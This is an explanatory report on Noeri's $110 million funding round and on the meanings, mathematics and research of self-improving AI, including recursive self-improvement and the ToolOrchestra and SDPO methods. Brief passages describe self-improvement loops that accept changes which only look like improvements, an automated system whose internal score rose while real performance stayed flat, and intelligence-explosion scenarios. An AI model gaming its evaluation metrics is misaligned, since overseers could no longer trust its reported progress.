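# Noeri's $110 Million Funding Round and the 2026 Investments in Self-Improving AI

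## The November 2026 round: who invested, how much, and what was not disclosed

Two Stanford University computer scientists, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, founded the American artificial intelligence company Noeri in 2026. It develops self-improving AI, a broad term for AI systems that help improve themselves or their successors. The company wants to sell software that businesses and scientific researchers would use to build specialised AI from their own data. Customers would own the AI they build. The software proposes changes to a customer's AI system, and a person approves each one. The name, the plural of the Latin *noerus* ("intelligent"), reflects the founders' view that the future belongs to many specialised AI systems rather than a few very large ones.

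On 16 November 2026, Noeri launched publicly and announced $110 million in funding. Menlo Ventures, a long-established Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the round. Four other venture capital firms joined: Madrona Venture Group of Seattle, Kindred Ventures, Wing Venture Capital and New Enterprise Associates (NEA). Such firms buy shares in young private companies, expecting most to disappoint and a few to grow enough to make up for the losses. The other three investors are operating companies. Nvidia designs the chips that train and run most large AI models, Cisco makes networking equipment, and Snowflake sells cloud software that businesses use to store and analyse their data.

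The sum is large for such a young company. *Noeri AI* (Kim, 2026) dates the founding to May, which would make Noeri about six months old at the announcement.

### Settling the list of investors

Press accounts list the investors slightly differently. *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* (Wheatley, 2026) leaves out Nvidia and calls Cisco's investing arm "Cisco Ventures". *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026) and *Noeri Raises $110 Million in Funding Led by Menlo Ventures* (Chaturvedi, 2026) both include Nvidia and use the name "Cisco Investments".

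Noeri's home page, *The plural of intelligence*, displays the logos of eight backers, including Menlo, Madrona and Nvidia, which confirms that Nvidia invested. For Cisco, the page shows only the parent company's logo and doesn't name the investing arm. "Cisco Ventures" looks like a mistake, because Cisco does its venture investing as Cisco Investments. The full list is therefore five venture firms and three operating companies.

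The news reports by Dina and Wheatley add little confirmation of the investor list, because both link to Noeri's press release and repeat it for most of the names. The list rests on Noeri's word, although a startup would have little to gain from displaying Nvidia's logo if Nvidia had not invested.

Menlo and Madrona are the only backers named in the line under the headline of that press release, *Noeri, Founded by Leading Stanford AI Professors, Launches with $110 Million* (2026). Madrona may therefore have played a larger part than the other firms that followed Menlo, but this is weak evidence, since a company can have many reasons for naming one investor before another.

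### The founders and their team

Choi studied computer engineering at Seoul National University and earned a doctorate in computer science at Cornell. According to Kim, she then taught at the University of Washington, served as a senior research director at Nvidia, and joined the Stanford faculty in 2025. She also led research at Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle. Her early work was on commonsense reasoning, the everyday inferences that are effortless for people but were long difficult for machines. She later turned to pluralistic alignment, which aims to fit AI to people's differing values, and more recently to AI for science. She holds a MacArthur Fellowship, often called the "genius grant".

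Guestrin directs the Stanford AI Lab. He co-created XGBoost, a widely used open-source program that makes predictions by combining many small decision trees. He also co-founded Turi, a machine learning company that Apple bought in 2016, and then led machine learning and AI at Apple. Noeri is his seventh startup. He researches continual learning, meaning AI that keeps improving after its release, and Noeri calls this work "the heart" of the company. Like Choi, he worked at the University of Washington before Stanford.

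The two are co-chief executives. The company's site lists both as current Stanford professors but does not explain how they divide their time between the university and the company. The founding team has seventeen other members, including the machine learning researchers Danqi Chen and Andreas Krause. Another is Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a professor at the University of California San Diego who has spent over a decade training language agents (language models that take many steps towards a goal) by trial and reward. Noeri has offices in Palo Alto and Zurich. Chaturvedi reports that the new money will pay for research and development and for hiring researchers and engineers in both cities.

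### How a venture round works

In a venture round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors. The money normally goes to the company for salaries, computing and other expenses, not to the founders. Existing shareholders keep their shares but own a smaller fraction of the company, which is called dilution.

The lead investor negotiates the price and other terms, usually puts in the largest amount, and often takes a seat on the board. The other investors then buy in on those terms. A strategic investor is an operating company that invests partly for business reasons, such as sales, supply or access to technology, though it may pay the same price per share as everyone else. Dina describes Cisco Investments, Nvidia and Snowflake as strategic investors in Noeri.

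The price of a round is usually expressed as a valuation, and there are two of them. The pre-money valuation is the value that the parties place on the company before the new cash arrives. The post-money valuation counts the new cash:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + amount invested

fraction sold = amount invested ÷ post-money valuation

Suppose a company has 8 million shares and sells 2 million new ones for $110 million. Each new share costs $55. At that price, the original 8 million shares are worth $440 million, which is the pre-money valuation, and all 10 million are worth $550 million, which is the post-money valuation. The new investors own 20% of the company and the existing shareholders own 80%. These numbers are invented, except for the $110 million, which is the size of Noeri's round.

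A valuation of this kind is less solid than it looks. In the example, investors paid $110 million for a fifth of the company, and the $550 million figure assumes that every other share is worth the same price, even though the shares carry different rights. Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which entitle them to take their money back before the founders and employees receive anything if another company buys the startup. If the company in the example sold for $110 million, the investors would receive all of it, despite owning only 20%. Giving up that right and taking 20% of the proceeds would earn them more only if the company sold for more than $550 million.

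Many startups also reserve shares for future employees before a round closes. If 1 million of the original 8 million shares were reserved this way, the shares people held before the round would be worth $385 million at the new price, not $440 million.

### The missing valuation

Dina, citing Bloomberg, which first reported the round, notes that Noeri did not disclose its valuation. The amount raised, $110 million, is not enough to determine it. The table is an illustration, not an estimate, of how widely the valuation could vary if the investors bought between 10% and 25% of the company, a common range for early rounds.

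| Fraction sold (assumed) | Post-money valuation | Pre-money valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,100 million | $990 million |
| 15% | $733 million | $623 million |
| 20% | $550 million | $440 million |
| 25% | $440 million | $330 million |

At the high end of the range, Noeri would be a "unicorn", a private company worth at least $1 billion. This would be the case if it sold 11% or less of the company for the $110 million. At the low end, it would be worth less than $500 million.

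For an investor's stake to grow tenfold, Noeri would have to reach a value of $4.4 billion if its post-money valuation was $440 million, or $11 billion if it was $1.1 billion. Both targets rise once later rounds dilute the early shareholders. A business that sells AI tools to a few hundred large companies might justify the smaller figure, but the larger one would require a bigger market or more remarkable technology. Without knowing the valuation, an outsider cannot tell which outcome the investors were hoping for.

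Companies often don't disclose their valuation, but some do. Recursive Superintelligence, which also set out in 2026 to build self-improving AI, raised $650 million at a stated valuation of $4.65 billion, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, an announcement by GV, one of the venture firms that led the round. The investors bought about 14% of the company if that valuation includes the $650 million, or about 12% if it doesn't. If Noeri also sold 14%, its $110 million round would value it at roughly $790 million, but there is no reason to assume that the two companies struck similar terms.

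### What else remains undisclosed

The published accounts do not break the $110 million down by investor. If the eight named backers supplied all of it and Menlo put in the most, then Menlo invested at least $13.75 million, an eighth of the total, though the true figure could be several times higher. No such minimum can be worked out for the other seven. Nvidia's logo appears on the site, for example, but its share could be $20 million or $1 million.

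It is also unclear whether Noeri has received the full sum in cash. Investors sometimes pay in instalments, releasing later portions when the company reaches agreed targets. Strategic investors sometimes contribute partly in kind, for example with computing credits, or sign a commercial agreement alongside the investment. The reports neither indicate nor rule out any of these arrangements at Noeri. The form of payment matters because a company with $110 million in cash can buy computing from any supplier, whereas one that received part of the sum as credits would have to spend that part with the investor who granted them.

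Chaturvedi and Kim also don't state the round's stage. Startups usually label their rounds in sequence, starting with "seed", then "Series A" and "Series B", and the label gives a rough idea of how much progress the company had made when it raised the money. The company's age suggests an early stage, but $110 million is far more than most seed rounds raise.

Noeri also did not disclose its revenue or customers. It invites companies to describe the agent they want to improve or build, and claims on its home page that its product works in production, but it names no customers there and gives no sales figures. Dina and Wheatley both recount the founders' work with a microbiology and immunology team at Stanford, the founders' own university, which wanted a cheaper way to use OpenAI's models. The idea for the company grew partly from that project, but the project doesn't show whether anyone pays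 for Noeri's solution.

The two weeks after the announcement brought little more. Chaturvedi's article, updated on 30 November, still contains no valuation, revenue or customer names.

Official filings may reveal more. American companies that raise money privately generally file a Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. The form covers the amount sold and the names of directors and executives, but it does not require the valuation or a list of investors. A company's certificate of incorporation can be more useful. In Delaware, where most venture-backed American startups incorporate, the certificate normally states how many preferred shares the company may issue and their original price, and data firms use those numbers to estimate valuations. If Noeri is a Delaware corporation, an outsider could eventually use its certificate to narrow the range in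 the table.

The announcement leaves open what kind of technology the investors backed, since "self-improving AI" can mean a business tool that revises its own instructions or a system that carries out AI research and builds its own successor. It is also unclear how much anyone can infer about Noeri's technology and prospects from the names of eight investors without knowing how much each invested or at what price.

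## Three meanings of self-improving AI

The term "self-improving AI" covers at least three kinds of system, and a company that has built one may be no closer to building the others.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, describe all such systems with one formula, which in simplified form reads:

next version = improver(current version, feedback)

The improver is the person, program or AI that proposes changes, tests them and selects which to keep. The feedback is information about how well the current version did. The thing that changes can be a model's weights (the numbers set during training), the training code that produces those weights, the scaffold (the code, instructions and tools around a model that turn it into an agent), or the improver itself.

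In *improvement in use*, a deployed system gets better at its task by changing its instructions, tools, weights or choice of models in response to results. Suppose a customer service agent keeps quoting an old refund policy. Surrounding software detects the complaints, adds an instruction to look up the policy before answering, and keeps the instruction if complaints fall. This change makes the agent better at handling refunds without making the software better at finding the agent's next fault. Noeri describes its product this way, as agents that learn from failures and corrections and build their own tools.

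In *automated AI research*, an AI system proposes, runs and evaluates experiments on how to build or train AI. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built at Stanford. Noeri's co-founder Yejin Choi is a co-author. A language model suggested ideas for training small models, other software turned each idea into code and ran it, and the language model received the scores before suggesting the next batch. Within ten rounds, the search found training recipes that beat the starting ones, though two of the three language models tested soon stopped finding better ideas. Only the small models changed from round to round, not the language model that suggested the ideas.

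*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is a loop in which the improved system carries out the next round of improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a practical test for RSI, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Each successor in turn must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor. If an AI research system needed 2,000 experiments to find an improvement and its successor needed 1,000 to find a similar one, they would have met this standard for one step.

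| | What changes | Who or what judges the change | Does one gain make the next easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in use | The scaffold, choice of models or weights of a deployed system | Results at work, automatic tests, or a person who approves changes | Usually not, because the improver stays the same |
| Automated AI research | Training code, model designs or settings, often for a different model | A score that people chose in advance | Only if the findings go into the next AI researcher |
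| Recursive self-improvement | The system that does the improving, or its successor | An outside test or, in the extreme case, an evaluator that the system can also change | It can, because the improved system does the next round |

Others use "RSI" differently. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. At the other extreme, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that some people apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most technology in history. It seems clearer to treat autonomy as a separate question, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does, noting that a recursive loop can include people, automatic tests and data centres as well as AI agents. A laboratory could therefore have a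 recursive loop even if people approve every experiment, while an AI that works alone all night on a fixed task might not have one.

### From proof to trial and error

The British statistician I. J. Good described the loop in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962). He reasoned that if engineers could build a machine as intelligent as a lizard, they could probably build one as intelligent as a baby at many times the cost, and a "baby Newton" for only a little more. They could then teach the machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

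Good gave the idea its lasting form three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed a version called "seed AI". According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), it differed in that the system improves its capacity to improve as well as its performance on tasks.

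Neither Good nor Yudkowsky had specified how a machine would determine whether a change to itself was good. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gave a mathematically exact answer by requiring a proof. A Gödel machine starts with two programs, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. It also holds axioms describing its hardware, its code, its goal and any available information about its environment. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

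"Leaving the code alone" includes continuing to search for a better rewrite. A valid proof therefore shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for an alternative, and Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the machine's axioms and resources.

To keep this guarantee, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Some true statements have no proof within a given set of axioms, as the logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, and many others have proofs too long to find in the time available. The difficulty is more basic for today's AI, because nobody has axioms from which to prove that a new instruction will make a language model handle refunds better.

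Engineers therefore replaced the proof with a trial. A system makes a change to itself, runs the new version on a set of tasks, and keeps the change if the score rises. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, is named for this substitution. Trials work on systems that no one fully understands, but a good score on the tested tasks doesn't guarantee good performance on others.

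Most current research is of this kind. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covers 1,250 papers on self-improvement from 2024 to 2026. Nearly all study "bounded self-refinement", the paper's term for a system improving against a fixed external evaluator. Very few study systems that also rewrite their own standard of success.

### A small model of repeated gains

Whether a loop fizzles out or takes off depends on how each gain compares with the one before. Suppose the first cycle of improvement adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and each later gain is *r* times the last:

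gain in cycle n = 10 × r^(n − 1)

total after n cycles = 10 × (1 − r^n) ÷ (1 − r), when r is not 1

If r is below 1, r^n shrinks towards zero and the total gain approaches 10 ÷ (1 − r). With r = 0.5, the limit is 20 points, so half of the total gain comes from the first cycle. If r is exactly 1, every cycle adds 10 points. If r is above 1, each cycle adds more than the last.

| r | First four gains | Total after 5 cycles | After 10 | After 20 | Limit |
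|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 100 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | None |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.28 | 74.4 | 259.6 | 1,866.9 | None |

It is hard to estimate r from early results. After two cycles, a loop with r = 0.9 has gained 19 points and one with r = 1.2 has gained 22, a difference that could easily be benchmark noise. After twenty cycles, the second loop has gained more than twenty times as much as the first.

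The outcome also depends on what a "point" measures. If every 10 points represent a doubling of efficiency, then r = 1 gives one doubling per cycle, which is already exponential growth. With r = 0.5, efficiency levels off at four times its starting level, or two doublings, so a loop whose gains shrink toward zero can still be worth a great deal to the company that owns it.

The model also measures time in cycles, not months. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the difference with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same ratio, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, an AI loop with r barely above 1 could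 be slow if each cycle requires a new data centre, or very fast if each cycle is an overnight software change.

What sets r? Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a "reproduction number", by analogy with the one for epidemics:

reproduction number = potential feedback × share that survives ÷ rate at which research gets harder

In an example with invented figures, each extra point of ability makes AI research 6% more productive, but only half of that benefit remains after testing and adoption. Each point also makes the next one 4% harder to find. The reproduction number is therefore 6 × 0.5 ÷ 4, or 0.75, and the gains shrink. If the company gets better at testing and adopting ideas, so that 80% of the benefit remains, the number rises to 1.2 and the gains grow, even though the AI is the same. When cycles are of equal length, the reproduction number passes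 1 when r does, although the two are different quantities.

Several things could keep r low. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily. Yudkowsky describes a harsher possibility, in which each equal step in performance takes a multiple of the computing the last one took, and the returns on reinvested effort almost immediately disappear.

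Computing power may limit progress even if ideas do not. An AI that thinks of a thousand promising experiments a day gains little if its owner has enough computing power to run only ten. Economists disagree about how serious this is. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Whitfill and Wu of four leading laboratories between 2014 and 2024. One version of the analysis found that research labour could substitute for computing power, but another, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced training runs, found that both were needed. Slow experiments also limit progress. In Burtsev's model, extra research effort cannot raise the speed of amplification above a limit set by how long an improvement takes to appear in a working successor.

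Weak evaluators cause harm that is harder to notice. If a test accepts changes that only look like improvements, part of each apparent gain is false, and the next round builds on it. Even a reliable test can slow progress if it depends on people. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once its AI writes code faster than engineers can check it.

Other factors raise r. A stronger model may write fewer bugs and waste fewer experiments, and later rounds can reuse tools and test suites from earlier ones. Sharing advances also helps. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can have a self-amplifying loop even if none has one alone, because an advance at one speeds up work at the others.

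Doubling the computing budget can double the pace of progress without strengthening the feedback, so rapid progress doesn't prove that the feedback loop is strong. Sunehag adds that progress can speed up even as comparable advances take more and more work, as long as the supply of work grows faster.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how close AI was to self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026. In their model, acceleration would sustain itself if a one-unit rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the figure at about 9% since the arrival of coding agents. This suggests that acceleration was not self-sustaining, but the estimate relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and the researchers think the figure has been rising.

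### Four hard cases

Engineers have long used programs that try many settings for a training run, such as how far the model's weights move at each step, and keep the best. This *automatic tuning of settings* is ordinary optimisation. People choose the settings to try and the score for comparing them, and the tuning program itself doesn't change. It becomes automated AI research when the system can also change the training method. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the language models in the experiment by Si and colleagues, found that a simpler version of the standard training algorithm worked better, then reached its best score through careful tuning. Much of the improvement came from tuning, but this was still automated research because the model was also free to change the algorithm.

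*A fixed model that rewrites its scaffold* can be an example of either improvement in use or recursive improvement. If the scaffold only contains instructions for serving customers, rewriting it is improvement in use. If it also contains the procedure for proposing rewrites, each change affects the next, and the loop is recursive. Liu and colleagues discuss STOP, a program that rewrites its own improvement procedure in this way. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also edit their own code. But since the underlying model never changes, such a loop can only find improvements that this model can generate, and r will probably fall below 1 once the loop has found the good ones.

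*A model fine-tuned on its own successes* is harder to classify. In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and the model trains on those before trying again. This resembles recursive self-improvement because each improved model produces the next round's training material. But the designers set the procedure for generating, filtering and training, and the filter still relies on an answer key. The model gets better at solving problems, not at inventing training methods. If a deployed model learned this way from real tasks, it would be improvement in use, through changes to the model's weights. In a laboratory, it is a training technique that repeats in a loop.

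Finally, self-improving AI can mean *an AI that speeds up the training of a different model*. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster on average, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. This is automated AI research, but it becomes a self-improvement loop only if someone applies the same techniques to training Claude's successor and gives that successor the next round of research. The loop still counts as recursive self-improvement even though the successor is a different model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the "self" in that term "purely structural".

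### "AI is code, and now AI can code"

GV sums up the thesis behind Recursive Superintelligence in those words, and concludes that connecting the two facts can close the self-improvement loop. The argument is appealing because both facts are largely true. It also skips some steps. Written out in full, it runs:

1. AI is code.
2. AI can write code.
3. So AI can improve AI.
4. The improved AI will be better at improving AI, which closes the loop.

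Only part of an AI system is code. A scaffold is code, but a language model is mostly billions of weights, which nobody can improve by editing them line by line. The weights come from running training code on large amounts of data with expensive chips, so an AI that rewrites the training code still needs the data and the chips to find out whether the rewrite helped. Even so, better code can greatly increase what the chips achieve. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

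**AI can write code.** Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026 and, according to Anthropic's October securities filing, more than 90% in September. It is less clear whether AI knows what to write. In Der Spiegel (2026), a sceptic named Yang objects that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Anthropic concedes that choosing goals remains a weakness, but says that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well.

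Anthropic also has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked Claude models for a better next step. The best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Both figures overstate the AI's judgement relative to the researchers', because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly and used another copy of Claude as the judge. The increase is therefore more informative than either figure.

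AI can improve AI, but its changes must be tested to see whether they help. Yang's other objection is that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. Research reviewed by Chen and colleagues gives this some support, finding that language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and can make their answers worse. But much of AI development comes with outside feedback, such as measurements of how long training takes and how many held-out problems a model gets right.

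There are even signs that AI systems can detect when a measure becomes misleading. Chen and colleagues describe an automated system that spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model. It detected that its internal score was setting records while outside performance stayed flat, and began to treat a high internal score as a warning. This step of the argument therefore holds where good tests exist, but it is much weaker for questions such as which line of research to fund next year.

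**The improved AI will be better at improving AI.** This is the least secure step because, as Liu and colleagues stress, an AI can be skilled at a task without being skilled at producing improvements. Si and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a model to have better research ideas, using experimental results as the reward. The model's average idea improved but its best ideas did not, because it settled on a few simple suggestions that reliably worked. The training therefore did little to make the model more useful for research, where one excellent idea can be worth more than a hundred decent ones.

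A defender of the argument can answer that AI companies are working hardest to improve their models' skills at programming and running experiments, so at least some of each gain should carry over to AI research. That seems likely, and a company could test it by giving an old model and its successor the same research problem and computing budget, then comparing how much work each needs to find an improvement of a given size.

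Even a closed loop would not make Good's explosion certain. If r is 0.5, each version still builds the next, but progress levels off at twice the first gain. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on a higher r, but GV's slogan does not.

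## How Noeri's system changes itself, and the research behind it

Noeri's product mostly improves a customer's AI system while it is in use, by proposing changes to it. Before the company existed, the founders and several colleagues published research on two of the harder kinds of change: choosing which model should handle each step, and retraining a model on its own mistakes. These papers contain far more technical detail than the company's descriptions of its product, but how much of the research the product uses isn't public.

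### The product loop, step by step

The loop starts with a record of tasks, failures and corrections. Noeri says that customers need little labelled data, meaning examples marked with the right answer. A hypothetical travel insurer, for example, might use an agent to read claim emails, look up the policy and draft replies for staff to send. If the agent keeps asking for receipts that claimants have already attached, staff will keep deleting that line from the drafts. The deletions reveal the fault without anyone labelling examples.

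The software then looks for a change that would prevent the fault. According to Dina, it can alter the instructions, the tools, the choice of model for each step and, "where it pays off", the models themselves. These changes differ in cost and in whether they work with closed models, whose owners keep the weights private.

| Change | Example at the insurer | Main cost | Possible with a closed model? |
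|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Check the attachments before asking for a receipt | Testing | Yes |
| Tools | A program that reads text in photographs of receipts | Writing and maintaining code | Yes |
| Choice of model | Send simple baggage claims to a cheaper model | Testing, and any extra mistakes | Yes |
| Weights | Train a small model on claims that staff corrected | Data, computing and later retraining | Only if the vendor offers training |

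Each proposal comes with an explanation, and a person accepts or rejects the proposal, much as programmers review each other's code. The reviewer might miss a harmful change. At the insurer, a useful explanation would include some of the emails the agent mishandled, the new instruction, and the results of rerunning the agent on old emails with that instruction.

Old records are less useful for testing long exchanges. If the changed agent asks a claimant a different question, the records don't contain the claimant's answer to it, so the insurer would have to try such a change on part of its live traffic. Noeri describes its research as having "every experiment run in production", which suggests it does some testing this way.

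Once the change is live, the software tracks quality and cost on the customer's own traffic, using measures the customer has chosen. This makes sense, because the insurer can learn little about how well a model reads a policy on lost luggage from its score on a public mathematics test. But outsiders will find it hard to compare Noeri's results with anyone else's, since each customer measures something different and may keep the figures private.

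This loop can work without the software getting better at proposing changes. But Noeri lists "systems that can optimize themselves" among its research aims, so it may want to build a recursive version later.

### What a change of model can save

Suppose the insurer's agent handles 100,000 emails a month with a large model that costs 10 cents an email, for a monthly bill of $10,000. The software finds that 80% of the emails are simple, and proposes sending them to a small model that costs a tenth as much:

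new bill = 20,000 × $0.10 + 80,000 × $0.01 = $2,800

The bill falls by 72%. In general:

share saved = share of requests moved × (1 − relative price of the cheaper model)

Here the saving is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If the small model were free but still handled 80% of the emails, the insurer would save 80%. Keeping the same small model and moving 90% of the emails to it would save slightly more, 81%.

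All this assumes that the small model handles the simple emails about as well as the large one. Suppose the large model makes a serious mistake on 2% of them and the small model on 4%. The insurer then has 1,600 more mistakes to fix each month. If each takes $5 of staff time, they cost $8,000, which is more than the $7,200 saved. The change saves money only if the small model's error rate is less than 1.8 percentage points above the large model's.

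The software could also let the small model pass difficult emails back. If it returned a tenth of its 80,000 emails, the insurer would pay both models for those 8,000 and the bill would be $3,600. The saving would shrink to 64%, but this would be worthwhile if the small model would have made most of its extra mistakes on those emails.

Measuring quality also takes time. By the usual statistical standards, the insurer would need to check about 1,100 replies from each model to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 4% one. At two minutes a reply, that is about 75 hours of work. Distinguishing 2% from 2.5% would take almost 14,000 replies from each model and more than 900 hours. The loop therefore takes much less work to run where failures come to light without anyone checking replies, for example when a claimant writes back to complain.

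### The Stanford microbiology project

The Stanford microbiology and immunology team whose project helped inspire Noeri wanted to spend less on OpenAI's models. According to Wheatley, Choi and Guestrin built a small model that learned to use OpenAI's older models. To their surprise, after fine-tuning, the small model did better on the team's projects than GPT-5, the more advanced model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

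No paper documenting the project appears to be public. Without one, it's hard to know what the task was, how the researchers scored it, how much the small model won by, or whether GPT-5 had the same tools and information. A weaker model that can search a laboratory's own records may easily beat a stronger one that can't, and the result would then reflect the records more than the training.

The founders also had good reason to choose their most impressive example. Still, the story is plausible because Choi had helped produce a similar public result.

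### A small model that manages larger ones

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to solve problems by calling tools and other models. Choi and Ximing Lu, a member of Noeri's founding team, are among the authors, who worked at Nvidia and the University of Hong Kong. The study is separate from the microbiology project. It used public benchmarks, and its small model could call GPT-5.

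The researchers began with a weakness of ready-made models. Neither GPT-5 nor Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, was good at matching the model to the job. When told to manage a group of models, GPT-5 gave most of the work to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same family, while Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5 despite the expense.

The researchers therefore trained Qwen3-8B to manage the others, and named the result Orchestrator-8B. It works for up to 50 turns, and in each one it reasons about the problem, calls a tool and reads the result. Its tools include web search, a program that runs code, specialised models for programming and mathematics, and general models such as GPT-5. The researchers ran each model on ten sample tasks and had another language model use the results to write a description of it for Orchestrator.

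The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training shifts its weights towards the choices that led to high scores. An attempt with a wrong final answer scored zero. The score for a successful attempt was a weighted sum of points for accuracy, low cost, speed and use of the user's preferred tools. Each measure was scaled from 0 to 1 across a batch of attempts.

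Here is an invented batch for a user who weights accuracy at 1, cost at 0.5, and the rest at 0.

| Attempt | Answer | Cost | Accuracy points | Cost points | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 4 cents | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.67 |
| B | Right | 20 cents | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.17 |
| C | Wrong | 12 cents | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.83 |

Training makes the choices in attempt A much more likely, those in B slightly more likely, and those in C less likely. The full method also divides each difference by the spread of the rewards. C used fewer resources than B but earned no reward, so the model gains nothing by saving resources when its answer is wrong.

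Real tasks of this kind with checkable answers are scarce, so the researchers created thousands of artificial ones in ten subject areas. A language model generated a database, some tools and a set of tasks, along with the correct actions for each task. The researchers discarded a task if its "correct" actions caused an error, if models failed it in all eight tries, or if it needed no action. They also varied the available tools and their prices so that Orchestrator would not just memorise which model to call. The training ran on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

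The researchers tested the result on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many disciplines; FRAMES, a test of reasoning about facts; and τ²-Bench, a test of using software tools. Cost and time are averages per task across HLE and FRAMES.

| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 cents | 19.8 min |
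| GPT-5 managing other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents | 13.6 min |
| Qwen3-8B with basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 cents | 2.2 min |
| Qwen3-8B managing other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents | 18.3 min |
| Orchestrator-8B | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents | 8.2 min |

Most of the small model's accuracy came from its access to larger ones. Qwen3-8B's score on HLE rose from 4.7 to 30.6 once it could call them, before any training. Training added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds. The technique therefore reduced cost more than it improved accuracy, and that saving is roughly what Noeri's customers would be paying for.

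Orchestrator scored only 2 to 2.5 points higher than GPT-5 with basic tools on each test, and its lead on τ²-Bench may not be real. OpenAI reported a score of 84.2 for GPT-5 on that test, above Orchestrator's 80.2, but Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7 in their own set-up. The cost advantage is much clearer, since Orchestrator cost about 70% less than GPT-5 with basic tools.

Orchestrator practised on tasks with known answers, and GPT-5 judged whether its answers matched them. The insurer has no such answers for new emails. Orchestrator also stopped learning when its training ended. For it to keep improving in use, a company would have to collect new tasks from its daily work, find out which attempts succeeded, and keep retraining the model.

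### Learning from an error message

Retraining on daily work would be easier if a model could learn from an explanation of what went wrong and not just from a score. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces a method for this called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Its co-authors include Guestrin and three members of Noeri's founding team: Jonas Hübotter, Thomas Kleine Buening and Andreas Krause. Noeri describes one of its research themes as learning "at test time and from rich feedback", which closely matches the paper's subject.

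GRPO, the usual approach and the one Su and colleagues also used, gives each attempt a single score. Every token in the attempt (a word or piece of a word) gets the same credit or blame. If a program of 200 lines fails because of one bad line, training discourages all 200. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all have the same score and the model learns nothing from them. Yet the computer may have reported exactly what went wrong, such as a division by zero on line 73.

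SDPO uses that report by giving the same model two roles, student and teacher:

1. The student answers the question.
2. The model receives feedback, such as an error message. If another of its attempts succeeded, that solution is included as well.
3. The teacher, which is the same model with the feedback in its prompt, rereads the answer and calculates how likely it would be to write each token.
4. Training shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the student becomes more likely to get the answer right without the feedback.

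The credit for each token is:

credit = log(probability with feedback ÷ probability without feedback)

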